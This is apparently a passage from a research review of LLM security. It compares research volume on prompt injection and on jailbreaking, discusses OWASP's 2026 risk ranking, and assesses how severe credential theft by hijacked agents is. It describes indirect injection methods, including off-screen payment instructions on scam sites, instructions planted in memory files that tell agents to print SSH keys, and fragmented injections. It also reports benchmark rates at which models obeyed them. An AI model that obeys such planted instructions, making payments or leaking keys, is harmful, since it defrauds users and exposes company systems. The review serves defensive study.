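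A paper can count in several rows, so the first five rows alone add up to 1,052, although only 863 papers discussed any attack. A paper also counts if it only cites an attack from earlier work. GCG, a well-known gradient search, appears in 376 papers, most of which must have been citing it or building on it. The 712 papers counted for jailbreaks each discuss at least one, though some may do so in a single sentence.

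The last column is a better measure of active research because it counts only attacks that a paper presented as its own. New attacks made up 31% of prompt injection's mentions and 22% of jailbreaking's, but jailbreaking still has more than four times as many new attacks.

Classification errors are unlikely to explain such a gap. Two experts checked 200 of the classifications and found 92% correct. Only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong category altogether. In a separate check of 13 papers, Gemini found 76 of the 85 attacks they described.

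The selection of papers is a bigger worry, since Promptfoo doesn't publish its criteria. Iyer and colleagues compared the database with the reference list of a survey of agent security by Kim and colleagues. The database contained only eight of the 26 attack papers on that list that fell within its scope. The techniques in the other 18 still appeared in the corpus, because papers in it cited them. The omissions therefore matter less for a list of attack types than for a count of papers, and the database may well be short of papers on prompt injection in particular.

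If the database has every paper on jailbreaking but only eight in 26 of those on prompt injection, a rough corrected count for prompt injection would be 192 × 26/8 = 624, still below the 712 for jailbreaking. The sample has only 26 papers, however, so the database could be missing a larger share of those on prompt injection.

### How the definition changes the result

Iyer and colleagues count an attack as prompt injection only if the instruction arrives through outside data, such as a web page, a file or a tool's description. If a user types an instruction to override the system prompt, they call it jailbreaking. They also put 36 types of "unauthorised execution" under jailbreaking, including ways to abuse an agent's tools, and cite InjecAgent as the source for this group, although it is a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. They classify getting a model to reveal its system prompt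 as information disclosure, whereas Perez and Ribeiro treated it as prompt injection in 2022.

The researchers also list how many types of attack each category contains, so we can estimate how much these choices matter. They list 316 types of jailbreaking and 47 of prompt injection. If we reclassify the 27 types of instruction hijacking, the 36 types of unauthorised execution and the seven types of system prompt extraction as prompt injection, jailbreaking has 253 types and prompt injection has 117.

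This count overstates prompt injection, since some of the types under unauthorised execution involve getting a model to write malicious code, which is ordinary jailbreaking. Even so, jailbreaking has more than twice as many types. The comparison counts types rather than papers, and the list includes some types that no paper in the corpus mentioned, so it is only a rough guide.

OWASP's wider definition of prompt injection would reverse the order, since nearly every jailbreak changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. OWASP's top ten has no separate entry for jailbreaking. Under this definition, at least 712 of the 932 papers discuss prompt injection, and it is the most researched attack, but only because jailbreaking is counted as part of it.

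### Prompt injection leads in research on agents

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 papers and divides them into uses of agents for security work, threats to agents, and defences. The groups overlap; AgentDojo, for example, appears under both threats and defences.

Of these papers, 86 deal with threats. The researchers labeled each one with every kind of attack it studies, so a paper can count more than once. They assigned 36 labels for injection and 25 for jailbreaking.

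Defences were counted more strictly. Of 123 papers on defences, 81 focused on stopping one main type of attack, and each of these counts only once.

| Main attack addressed | Defence papers |
|---|---|
| Injection | 30 |
| Agent manipulation, such as misuse of tools | 18 |
| Poisoning and extraction | 15 |
| Jailbreaking | 9 |
| Red-teaming, including automated searches for weaknesses | 5 |
| Pre-execution attacks, such as compromised plugins | 3 |
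| Prompt infection, which spreads from agent to agent | 1 |

Injection therefore leads in research on both attacks and defences, and its lead over jailbreaking is much wider for defences.

The size of the lead depends partly on the counting rule. Shahriar and colleagues also counted each defence paper under every attack it addresses. By that count, agent manipulation led prompt injection by 19 papers to 14 among defences that use an external monitor. Agent manipulation is a broad category, and many papers touch on it without making it their main subject.

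The survey's categories probably lead it to undercount prompt injection. It cites Perez and Ribeiro's goal hijacking under agent manipulation and discusses the indirect injections of Greshake and colleagues under attacks on an agent's reasoning. Prompt infection, a self-copying form of prompt injection, has its own row. Counting all of these as prompt injection would presumably increase its lead.

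The two reviews disagree mainly because they cover different systems. Anyone with access to a chatbot can study jailbreaks, while studying indirect injection requires an application that reads outside material. Even in the survey of agents, the most studied attack route was the conversation itself (the user's request or the system prompt), which 57% of the 74 papers with an identifiable route used. Shahriar and colleagues suspect that researchers chose this route for convenience, because such experiments need no tools or stored memory. Of those papers, 23 studied jailbreaking and 13 studied injection. Almost all of the 24 papers in which the attack arrived through a tool's response were about injection.

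Prompt injection is the most researched attack on agents, at least in this survey. If "LLM applications" also includes ordinary chatbots, jailbreaking has received more attention, unless one defines prompt injection as broadly as OWASP does.

### How the balance has changed

Research has been shifting toward prompt injection. Iyer and colleagues also sorted attacks by the attacker's goal. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the share of distinct attacks that aimed to bypass safety training fell from 92% to 74%, while the share that aimed to hijack systems and tools rose from 5% to 16%.

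An attack counts as a safety bypass if the harm lies in what the model writes, such as malware code. It counts as hijacking if the model has to do something, such as call a tool or change a file. Hijacking overlaps heavily with prompt injection, since 45 of the 68 types of hijacking attack work by indirect injection.

Safety bypass fell as a share of the field, but the number of new jailbreaks still rose because the field grew quickly. The corpus has 42 papers with attacks from the second half of 2023 and 259 from the first half of 2026, even though the researchers consulted the database in April, before that half-year ended. The early percentages are based on few papers and could easily be off by several points.

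Classification errors probably don't account for the trend. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified 200 of the attacks, its label for the attacker's aim matched Gemini's in 94.5% of cases. The labels differed between safety bypass and hijacking in only 3%.

After this shift, the gap was still 58 percentage points, down from 87. If it kept closing at the same rate, hijacking would catch up in about five more years. A straight line is a poor way to forecast research, and hijacking could catch up sooner because agents are spreading quickly.

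### What the size of other reviews adds

Most reviews in this field are much smaller. According to Iyer and colleagues, surveys compiled by hand typically cover 50 to 150 papers. Xu and Parhi's survey of attacks on LLMs covers roughly 150, and Kim and colleagues' survey of agents covers 128. Wang and colleagues looked specifically for prompt injection and collected 37 papers on attacks and 41 on defences up to October 2025.

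A review's size depends on the reviewers' effort and scope as well as the amount of research, so these totals can't show which attack is the most studied. They do help interpret the figure of 192, since Wang and colleagues' 37 attack papers are about a fifth of that number. The later end date and different selection rules explain some of the difference, but much of it presumably comes from papers that only mention a prompt injection attack, so it would be a mistake to describe the 192 as studies of prompt injection.

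The larger counts are also samples. Iyer and colleagues put the number of papers on LLM security at more than 10,000, so even their corpus covers less than a tenth of the field.

### How OWASP ranks the risks

Practitioners' priorities look different from the paper counts. On 3 August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its LLM top ten, which again ranks prompt injection first. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the full ranking and the changes from 2025.

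| 2026 | Risk | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (the model can do more than it should) | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (attackers or faults run up huge costs) | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure, formerly system prompt leakage | 7 |
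| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in document search) | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incidents and built classifiers to sort them; 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. The community vote carries three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders told ReversingLabs that they kept the incidents' weight low so that a single noisy year couldn't override the judgement of hundreds of people.

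Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top by incidents. The two rankings agreed fairly well on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

A simple calculation suggests how much prompt injection's first place owes to the vote. Suppose OWASP had averaged the two rankings with these weights. Prompt injection came first in one and no better than 11th in the other, so its average would be at least

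0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

If OWASP had averaged ranks, a risk that came second in both the vote and the incident data would have averaged 2 and beaten prompt injection. Sensitive information disclosure apparently did come second in both, since Invicti describes full agreement between the vote and the incidents. OWASP therefore presumably combined scores of some kind instead of ranks, and prompt injection must have won the vote by a wide margin.

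Prompt injection could miss the top ten and still account for up to about 600 of the 6,639 incidents. If each incident counts under one risk, at least ten other risks each had as many incidents as prompt injection or more, so its share is at most one eleventh. The real number may be far smaller, but the ranking alone isn't enough to tell.

OWASP's incident records mix product flaws with actual harm because they come from both public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. An entry in a vulnerability database describes a flaw in a product, which a researcher may have found before any criminal did. EchoLeak has such an entry, though Microsoft said that no customers were affected. The records therefore can't be used to count successful attacks on real victims.

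Research doesn't follow the incidents closely either. Only 49 papers in Iyer and colleagues' corpus discuss attacks that disrupt a service or run up its costs, yet unbounded consumption rose four places on OWASP's list. Misinformation often involves no attacker, so a count of attack papers would miss most of it.

Practitioners read the research, so the vote and the paper counts are not independent signs of danger. Prompt injection is also the oldest and best-known weakness specific to LLMs, and some of the practitioners' concern may reflect how much they have heard about it.

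### Does good defence explain the low count?

OWASP explained the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti, which sells application security products, went further and said that low counts mean the defences are working.

Prompt injection was the main concern of 30 of the 81 defence papers in the survey of agents, and some newer models resist familiar attacks far better than 2024 models did. But Shahriar and colleagues warn that their figures measure attention, not effectiveness. Of the 92 papers that propose or test a defence, 36 discuss its drawbacks only in general terms, and many of these proposals have had little practical testing.

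Other evidence counts against the explanation that the models' resistance is keeping the count low. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they attacked, and participants in Gray Swan's competition found successful attacks on every model. Shahriar and colleagues describe experiments on commercial agents, including Anthropic's Computer Use, in which manually written injections on trusted websites worked almost every time. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's project on generative AI security, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

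Limiting what the model can do, which is OWASP's main recommendation, might still reduce the number of reported incidents. If an agent can read only one customer's record, a successful injection may cause nothing worth reporting.

The main difficulty is that a low count could result from either good defence or a lack of attacks. OWASP would need other evidence to tell which, such as the number of attempts that defenders block or a comparison of well-protected and poorly protected products.

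### Three other explanations

A vulnerability record may name only the harm from a prompt injection, not the injection itself. EchoLeak is officially recorded as an "information disclosure vulnerability", and the GitHub Copilot flaw as "remote code execution". A classifier reading the EchoLeak record could reasonably choose either sensitive information disclosure or improper output handling, which in the 2026 edition covers software that automatically fetches links in a model's output, as the browser did in that attack.

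Excessive agency overlaps with prompt injection in the same way. Infosecurity Magazine describes it as damaging actions that follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", and an injected instruction is one way to manipulate an output. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third partly because incidents supported the higher ranking, and some of those incidents may have begun with an injection. Of the explanations for the gap, this overlap has the clearest support, because two of the best-known cases show how it can happen. Re-sorting the 6,639 incidents by cause would show how much of the gap it explains.

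Many attacks never get an entry in a database. The GitHub MCP and Comet flaws had no CVE number, and AWS disputed that AgentCorruption was a vulnerability. If someone hijacks an agent that a company built for its own use, there may be no public record unless the company publishes one. The company may not know about the attack, since a successful injection can still produce an ordinary-looking answer.

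Under-reporting affects every risk on the list, but probably not equally. A person who acts on a false answer from a chatbot often discovers the mistake later and can complain. This difference in reporting would raise misinformation's share of reported incidents and lower prompt injection's, which is the pattern OWASP found.

Criminals may rarely use prompt injection because older methods work well enough. Most of the malicious skills that Chen and colleagues found on SkillsMP were conventional malware, and few relied on written instructions alone.

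Agents may also not be capable enough to be worth attacking. Shahriar and colleagues describe WASP, a test by Evtimov and colleagues of web agents using models such as Claude Sonnet 3.7. Simple injections diverted the agents in up to 86% of cases, but the agents completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Evtimov and colleagues called this "security by incompetence", and it disappears as agents improve.

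These explanations could all be partly true. None of them shows that prompt injection is harmless, and the low count isn't evidence that defences have worked. OWASP's ranking of prompt injection first is best understood as a judgement by people who know the systems well about what could go wrong.

### Hidden payment instructions on real websites

There is direct evidence that criminals have begun to try indirect prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns on live websites. In both, the attackers pushed their pages up the search results to make agents more likely to find them, a method that Greshake and colleagues had predicted in 2023. The attackers hid the instructions from people by placing them off the edge of the screen or in structured data meant for machines.

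One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It told any agent working on a coding task that it needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. The key was bogus and the money went to the attackers. The attackers also tried to cheat human developers through the site, so they may have added the injection to an existing scam with little effort.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a slightly misspelled address. Its hidden text told agents to treat the site as the authoritative DeBank and rank it first. The attackers apparently wanted the agent to recommend the site to a person, who would then lose money.

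Zscaler built its own agent and ran it on both sites with 26 models in an isolated environment. With four of the models (15%), including versions of Llama and Gemini, the agent made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly classified the imitation DeBank site as legitimate when given that site alone. When Zscaler also supplied the real site for comparison, no model made this error.

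The two results suggest different remedies. A spending limit or a request for approval would stop the payment regardless of the model's output. Giving the model a trustworthy source to check against helped with the fake DeBank site. This is easy in a test but harder when the user has asked the agent to find the right site.

The campaigns show that attackers are planting injections for profit, and the tests show that some models would have obeyed them, but neither shows how many real agents visited the sites or paid. A victim might not notice a $3 payment or bother to report it. The sites also didn't depend on a flaw in any one product, so they had no obvious place in a vulnerability database.

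## How credential theft ranks among the outcomes

In both campaigns that Zscaler found, the attackers were after money, not credentials. Two campaigns are too few to rank outcomes, so any ranking of credential theft has to rely on papers, tests and severity ratings. These measure, respectively, how often researchers study an outcome, how often attackers achieve it in tests, and how much harm it does.

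### How often researchers study it

Wang and colleagues sorted 37 attack papers by the attacker's goal. In 30 papers, the goal was to damage integrity, mostly by making the model or agent do the attacker's task. Four papers were about confidentiality and two were about availability. The remaining paper is apparently about fingerprinting, which is working out which model an application uses.

All four confidentiality papers are labeled "data leakage", so at most four of the 37 papers (11%) are about credential theft. Six papers, two more than for data leakage, are about tampering with scores, mostly scores given by AI reviewers.

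The labels probably understate the interest in theft, because an attack that hijacks an agent's actions could also make the agent hand over a key. Theft is more prominent in benchmarks for agents. It makes up 32 of the 62 attacker cases in InjecAgent and 11 of the 56 attacks in INFUSE, where Nguyen and colleagues group SSH keys and other credentials with data exfiltration. Another 12 INFUSE attacks give the attacker extra privileges, for example by creating an administrator account or changing the list of keys that a machine accepts, so the attacker can get a working credential without stealing one.

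### How often it succeeds

Few tests report results for credentials separately, and those that do disagree.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). They used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, in which the agent sees a customer's personal data as it works. They injected instructions to email some of this data to the attacker, varying only which data the agent was to send.

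A request for the password alone failed against every model except Llama 4. A request for other personal data, such as the account balance and address, succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4. But the models were more likely to leak the password when the attacker asked for other data along with it. When the request included one other item, GPT-3.5 leaked the password in three of the 16 tasks and Llama 4 in two. When it included two other items, every model except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 leaked the password at least occasionally.

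Alizadeh and colleagues noticed that the models were especially cautious about the word "password", probably because of their safety training. These models are now old, and the same caution may not extend to less familiar kinds of credential, such as the cloud credentials that Zenity's agent disclosed.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in Claude Code and Codex. They planted instructions in files that these agents treat as guidance from the user, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentage of ten trials in which each model followed the planted instruction.

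| Model | Add code that prints the user's private SSH key | Install an old package with known flaws | Recommend a certain credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 100 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Ten trials are very few, but Gadgil and colleagues used the same SSH instruction in several longer experiments. Across all the trials, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each had 70 chances to add the code and never did. This is fairly good evidence that they recognised this particular instruction, though all 70 trials used the same wording.

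The columns are harder to compare with each other because each instruction was in a different file, and Gadgil and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across goals for that reason. GPT-5.2 scored zero on the package because it didn't run the installation, although it seemed to accept the instruction as legitimate. The SSH code only printed the key, so an attacker would still have needed a way to collect it.

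*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports a very different result for coding editors. The researchers built 314 attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and hid them in files of coding rules. They set the editors to run commands without user approval. In the editor Cursor, attacks meant to obtain credentials succeeded 68% of the time, ranking eighth of 11 categories. Attacks that explored the system succeeded 91% of the time, attacks in the "impact" category 83%, and exfiltration attacks 56%.

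These figures count an attack as successful if the editor ran a matching command, even if the command didn't have its full effect. The researchers had also removed words such as "steal" from the instructions. The use of older models explains some of the difference from the zeros in *Bad Memory*, but the neutral wording probably matters too. A request to search some files looks like routine administration, whereas code that prints a private key is hard to justify as innocent.

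#### Tests that group credentials with other data

*Divide and Inject* (2026), which tests an attack that splits an injected instruction into fragments, reports that data exfiltration from email succeeded 79.4% of the time, the highest rate for any combination of environment and goal. Exfiltration succeeded 73.0% of the time on GitHub and 54.0% on Slack, so the environment may matter as much as the goal.

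*Hidden in Memory* found a different order. Attempts to plant a false memory in GPT-5.4 succeeded 26.1% of the time when the goal was to steal data or compromise privacy, compared with 42.7% for commercial manipulation. Only one of 675 attempts to plant a memory for data theft succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) separates attacks that only change a browser agent's answer from those that change something in an application. With up to 64 attempts per task, answer attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded on 8% and 29%, respectively. Credential theft can fall into either group, because a key can leak in an answer, as data did in EchoLeak, or through an action such as sending an email.

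*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested five attacker goals on OpenClaw, an agent that can use a person's files, email and chat accounts. One goal was to find the secrets of a cryptocurrency wallet and email them to the attacker. The others were to transfer cryptocurrency, switch off the firewall, run the attacker's program and forward a summary of the inbox.

The main results are broken down by channel, not by goal, but the group chat results still allow a comparison. There, attacks achieved all five goals in all three chat apps with each of five models. OpenClaw gave messages from other group members the same role as messages from the user. Any caution the models had about secrets evidently didn't help when OpenClaw presented a stranger's request as the user's own.

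Together, these tests don't support a general ranking of outcomes by success rate. Strong models seem to refuse obvious requests for credentials more reliably than they refuse many other injected requests, but an attacker can disguise the request or exploit software that mislabels it.

### Published severity ratings

One review, *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), does rate a form of credential theft on its own. The review drew on 198 papers to rate 52 threats to LLM systems, including "API key stealing", using two methods. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual method for vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue, gives a score of up to 10. OWASP's risk rating scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 9 each, and the review also multiplied the two, for a maximum of 81.

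| Threat | CVSS | OWASP risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Remote code execution | 8.3 (high) | 60.8 (critical) |
| Agent infection, which spreads between agents | 7.5 (high) | 51.7 (critical) |
| API key stealing | 5.8 (medium) | 44.5 (critical) |
| Token wasting, which runs up the victim's costs | 6.9 (medium) | 40.5 (critical) |
| Poisoning a document store | 4.2 (medium) | 30.2 (medium) |
| User data exfiltration | 3.1 (low) | 24.4 (high) |

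Under OWASP's method, API key stealing ranks fifth of the 52 threats and first of the 17 that affect confidentiality. Under CVSS, it ties for 26th.

Moia and colleagues made the same assumptions about how the attacker gets in when they calculated CVSS scores for key stealing and remote code execution. The scores differ only because they rated the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as all low for a stolen key and all high for remote code execution. Someone who assumed that the key opened an administrator's account could reasonably rate all three effects as high, which would give key stealing the same score as remote code execution, 8.3.

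OWASP's method includes some factors that CVSS leaves out, such as the attacker's motive and how hard it is to trace the attacker's actions to a person. Moia and colleagues gave API key stealing the maximum score for both. This makes sense, since a thief's requests can look like the owner's in the logs.

The researchers based all these scores on their own judgement and describe them as reference points, not exact measurements. They also assumed that the system was vulnerable to each threat and ignored business losses, which can be the main cost of a stolen key.

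Kenney and colleagues rate several credential threats too. They score reuse of a long-lived token at 20 out of 25 without a vault and 8 with one. But nearly all of their eight threats concern credential handling, so the scores can't show how theft compares with deleted files or fraudulent payments.

OWASP's top ten has no separate entry for credential theft. Its second-ranked risk, sensitive information disclosure, covers credentials along with personal and financial data, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Such disclosure is typically accidental, with a user entering sensitive data that later reaches someone else, so the ranking is weak evidence of how credential theft ranks.

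The list doesn't show which outcome is worst either, because it ranks several kinds of security risk. Excessive agency, for example, is a weakness in how a system is set up, and prompt injection is a method of attack.

### What a stolen token adds

An attacker who hijacks an agent is usually limited to the agent's tools and subject to its developer's checks. With a stolen bearer token, the attacker can bypass both and send requests the model would have refused.

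A stolen token can also give an attacker access to other systems, as in AgentCorruption. The attacker then no longer needs the original agent, and the company may have to investigate systems that the agent never used.

Even if a developer removes the malicious document, switches to a better model and blocks the route the data took, a thief who has stolen a token from the agent will still have access until the token expires or someone revokes it. This can take a long time. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research by Meli and others, which found that many secrets published on GitHub stayed valid long after their owners had uploaded them.

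A company that discovers the theft of a token can usually cancel it within minutes. If the thief hasn't used it yet, the loss may amount to some staff time and a short interruption. Leaked medical records are worse in this respect, because nobody can make them secret again.

### Comparison with other grave outcomes

| Outcome | What limits the damage | What the victim has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | The credential's permissions and lifetime | Cancel it and check how the thief used it |
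| Remote code execution | What the attacker's program can reach | Clean the machine and replace any credentials on it |
| Unauthorised payment | The balance or spending limit | Recover the money, if possible |
| Destructive action | The agent's permissions and the quality of backups | Restore the data |
| Poisoned memory | What the agent can do in later sessions | Find and remove the false entry |

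Remote code execution is generally worse than credential theft on the same computer, because an attacker who can run code can often steal the credentials too. A program running with the developer's privileges can read the developer's keys, change files or install malware. However, a stolen cloud key could do far more harm than code running in an isolated container with nothing valuable in it.

An unauthorised payment causes a loss immediately, while a stolen credential may never cause one. But the loss from a payment is often easier to limit. *LivePI* included both a cryptocurrency transfer and the theft of wallet secrets among its attack goals. A transfer takes a fixed sum, but a thief with the wallet's recovery secret can take everything in it, including later deposits. The owner can't cancel the secret, so the only remedy is to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

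The harm from a destructive action depends heavily on backups. Deleting a folder that the company copies every night is a nuisance, whereas deleting the only copy of a customer database could be worse than most thefts. Hu and colleagues also list destructive attacks on credentials, in which a malicious tool deletes or encrypts the user's own credentials, possibly locking the user out without giving the attacker access.

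Poisoned memory, like credential theft, can outlast the session. In *Bad Memory*, Opus 4.7 refused the SSH instruction every time, but in all ten trials where it encountered the instruction in two separate sessions, it left the instruction in the memory file. Haiku 4.5, which followed the instruction 80% of the time in single sessions, could have read the same file later. Gadgil and colleagues point out that users may switch to a weaker model when they approach a usage limit.

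Repetition made Haiku more likely to add the code, from 60% of first sessions to 100% of second sessions, when a file from the first session could already contain the code. Replacing the stolen SSH key would not have removed the instruction, so the next session could have exposed the new key. However, getting such an instruction into the file was difficult because the agents rarely overwrote these files in response to outside content, unlike the automatic memory systems in *MemoryDojo*.

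### One attack on three agents

Suppose a company has three agents that each read a supplier's web page every hour and write a report on stock levels. An attacker adds an instruction to the page for agents to send any credentials they have to an outside address, and all three agents follow it. After three days the company notices the altered page and blocks it, but doesn't realise that credentials have leaked. It discovers the leak a week later and cancels all the leaked credentials.

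The agents differ only in their access:

- **No credentials.** The agent reads public pages and nothing else.
- **A long-lived cloud key.** The key never expires. It can read, change and delete all 200 folders in the company's cloud account.
- **A 15-minute narrow token.** The agent gets a new token for each hourly run, which can only read the folder of stock figures.

| | No credentials | Long-lived cloud key | 15-minute narrow token |
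|---|---|---|---|
| Folders exposed | 0 | 200 | 1 |
| Possible actions | None in the account | Read, change, delete | Read |
| Total access | None | Up to 10 days | Up to 18 hours |
| Access after the page is blocked | None | 7 days | At most 15 minutes |

The 18 hours come from 72 hourly runs, each giving the attacker a new token for up to 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes is plenty of time to copy one folder, so the short lifetime hardly protects the stock figures. The main benefit of the short lifetime is that access ends almost as soon as the company blocks the page, even though nobody yet knows about the theft.

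The narrow permissions protect the other 199 folders. If the 15-minute token had the same permissions as the cloud key, the attacker could delete everything during the first run. If it could also create accounts, the attacker could set up a new administrator and keep access after the token expired. INFUSE includes attacks of this kind. A short lifetime is therefore a poor substitute for narrow permissions. By contrast, a permanent key that could only read the stock folder would expose the figures for ten days, but nothing else.

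The agent without credentials can also do harm. The attacker could have used the altered page to falsify the agent's report, leading the company to order far too much from one supplier. That could easily cost the company more than having some stock figures stolen through the narrow token.

### Is credential theft a means or an outcome?

One objection is that nobody loses money or data until the attacker uses the stolen token. MITRE ATT&CK supports this view, since it lists credential access as a separate stage from exfiltration and impact. Hu and colleagues likewise separate credential harvesting from credential abuse in malicious tools. Ranking a theft alongside the deletion it made possible would count the same attack twice.

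Stealing a credential is only a step towards some further harm, but so is running a program (remote code execution) or saving a false preference (poisoned memory). Credential theft is best compared with these two outcomes, because all three give the attacker a capability. A fraudulent payment or a deleted database, by contrast, is a loss in itself, and its size can be measured directly.

Credential theft also causes problems before anyone misuses the credentials. A company that suspects a theft has to act as if the credentials were stolen, because it may not be able to tell a thief's requests from its own. In 2024, for example, Hugging Face advised users to replace credentials, some of which may never have been stolen.

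### Does the severity belong to the permissions?

A stronger objection is that the severity of credential theft depends entirely on what the stolen credential lets an attacker do. The example supports this, since the same theft exposed 200 folders through one agent and one folder through another. The CVSS scores also support it, because the gap between a stolen key and remote code execution comes entirely from assumptions about damage. On this view, the main problem is that someone gave an agent too much access, which an attacker can exploit without stealing anything.

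Permissions determine the worst an attacker can do, whether or not the key leaks. Even if a vault had kept the cloud key from the agent, an attacker who could steer the agent might still have deleted all 200 folders in the first hour.

Credential theft makes the worst case more likely and harder to stop. If the key had been in a vault, the attacker would have needed the agent to make each request, and any approval step or spending limit in the agent's software would still have applied. Blocking the page would then have ended the attacker's access after three days. The stolen key let the attacker avoid those checks and gave them another week to look through the account.
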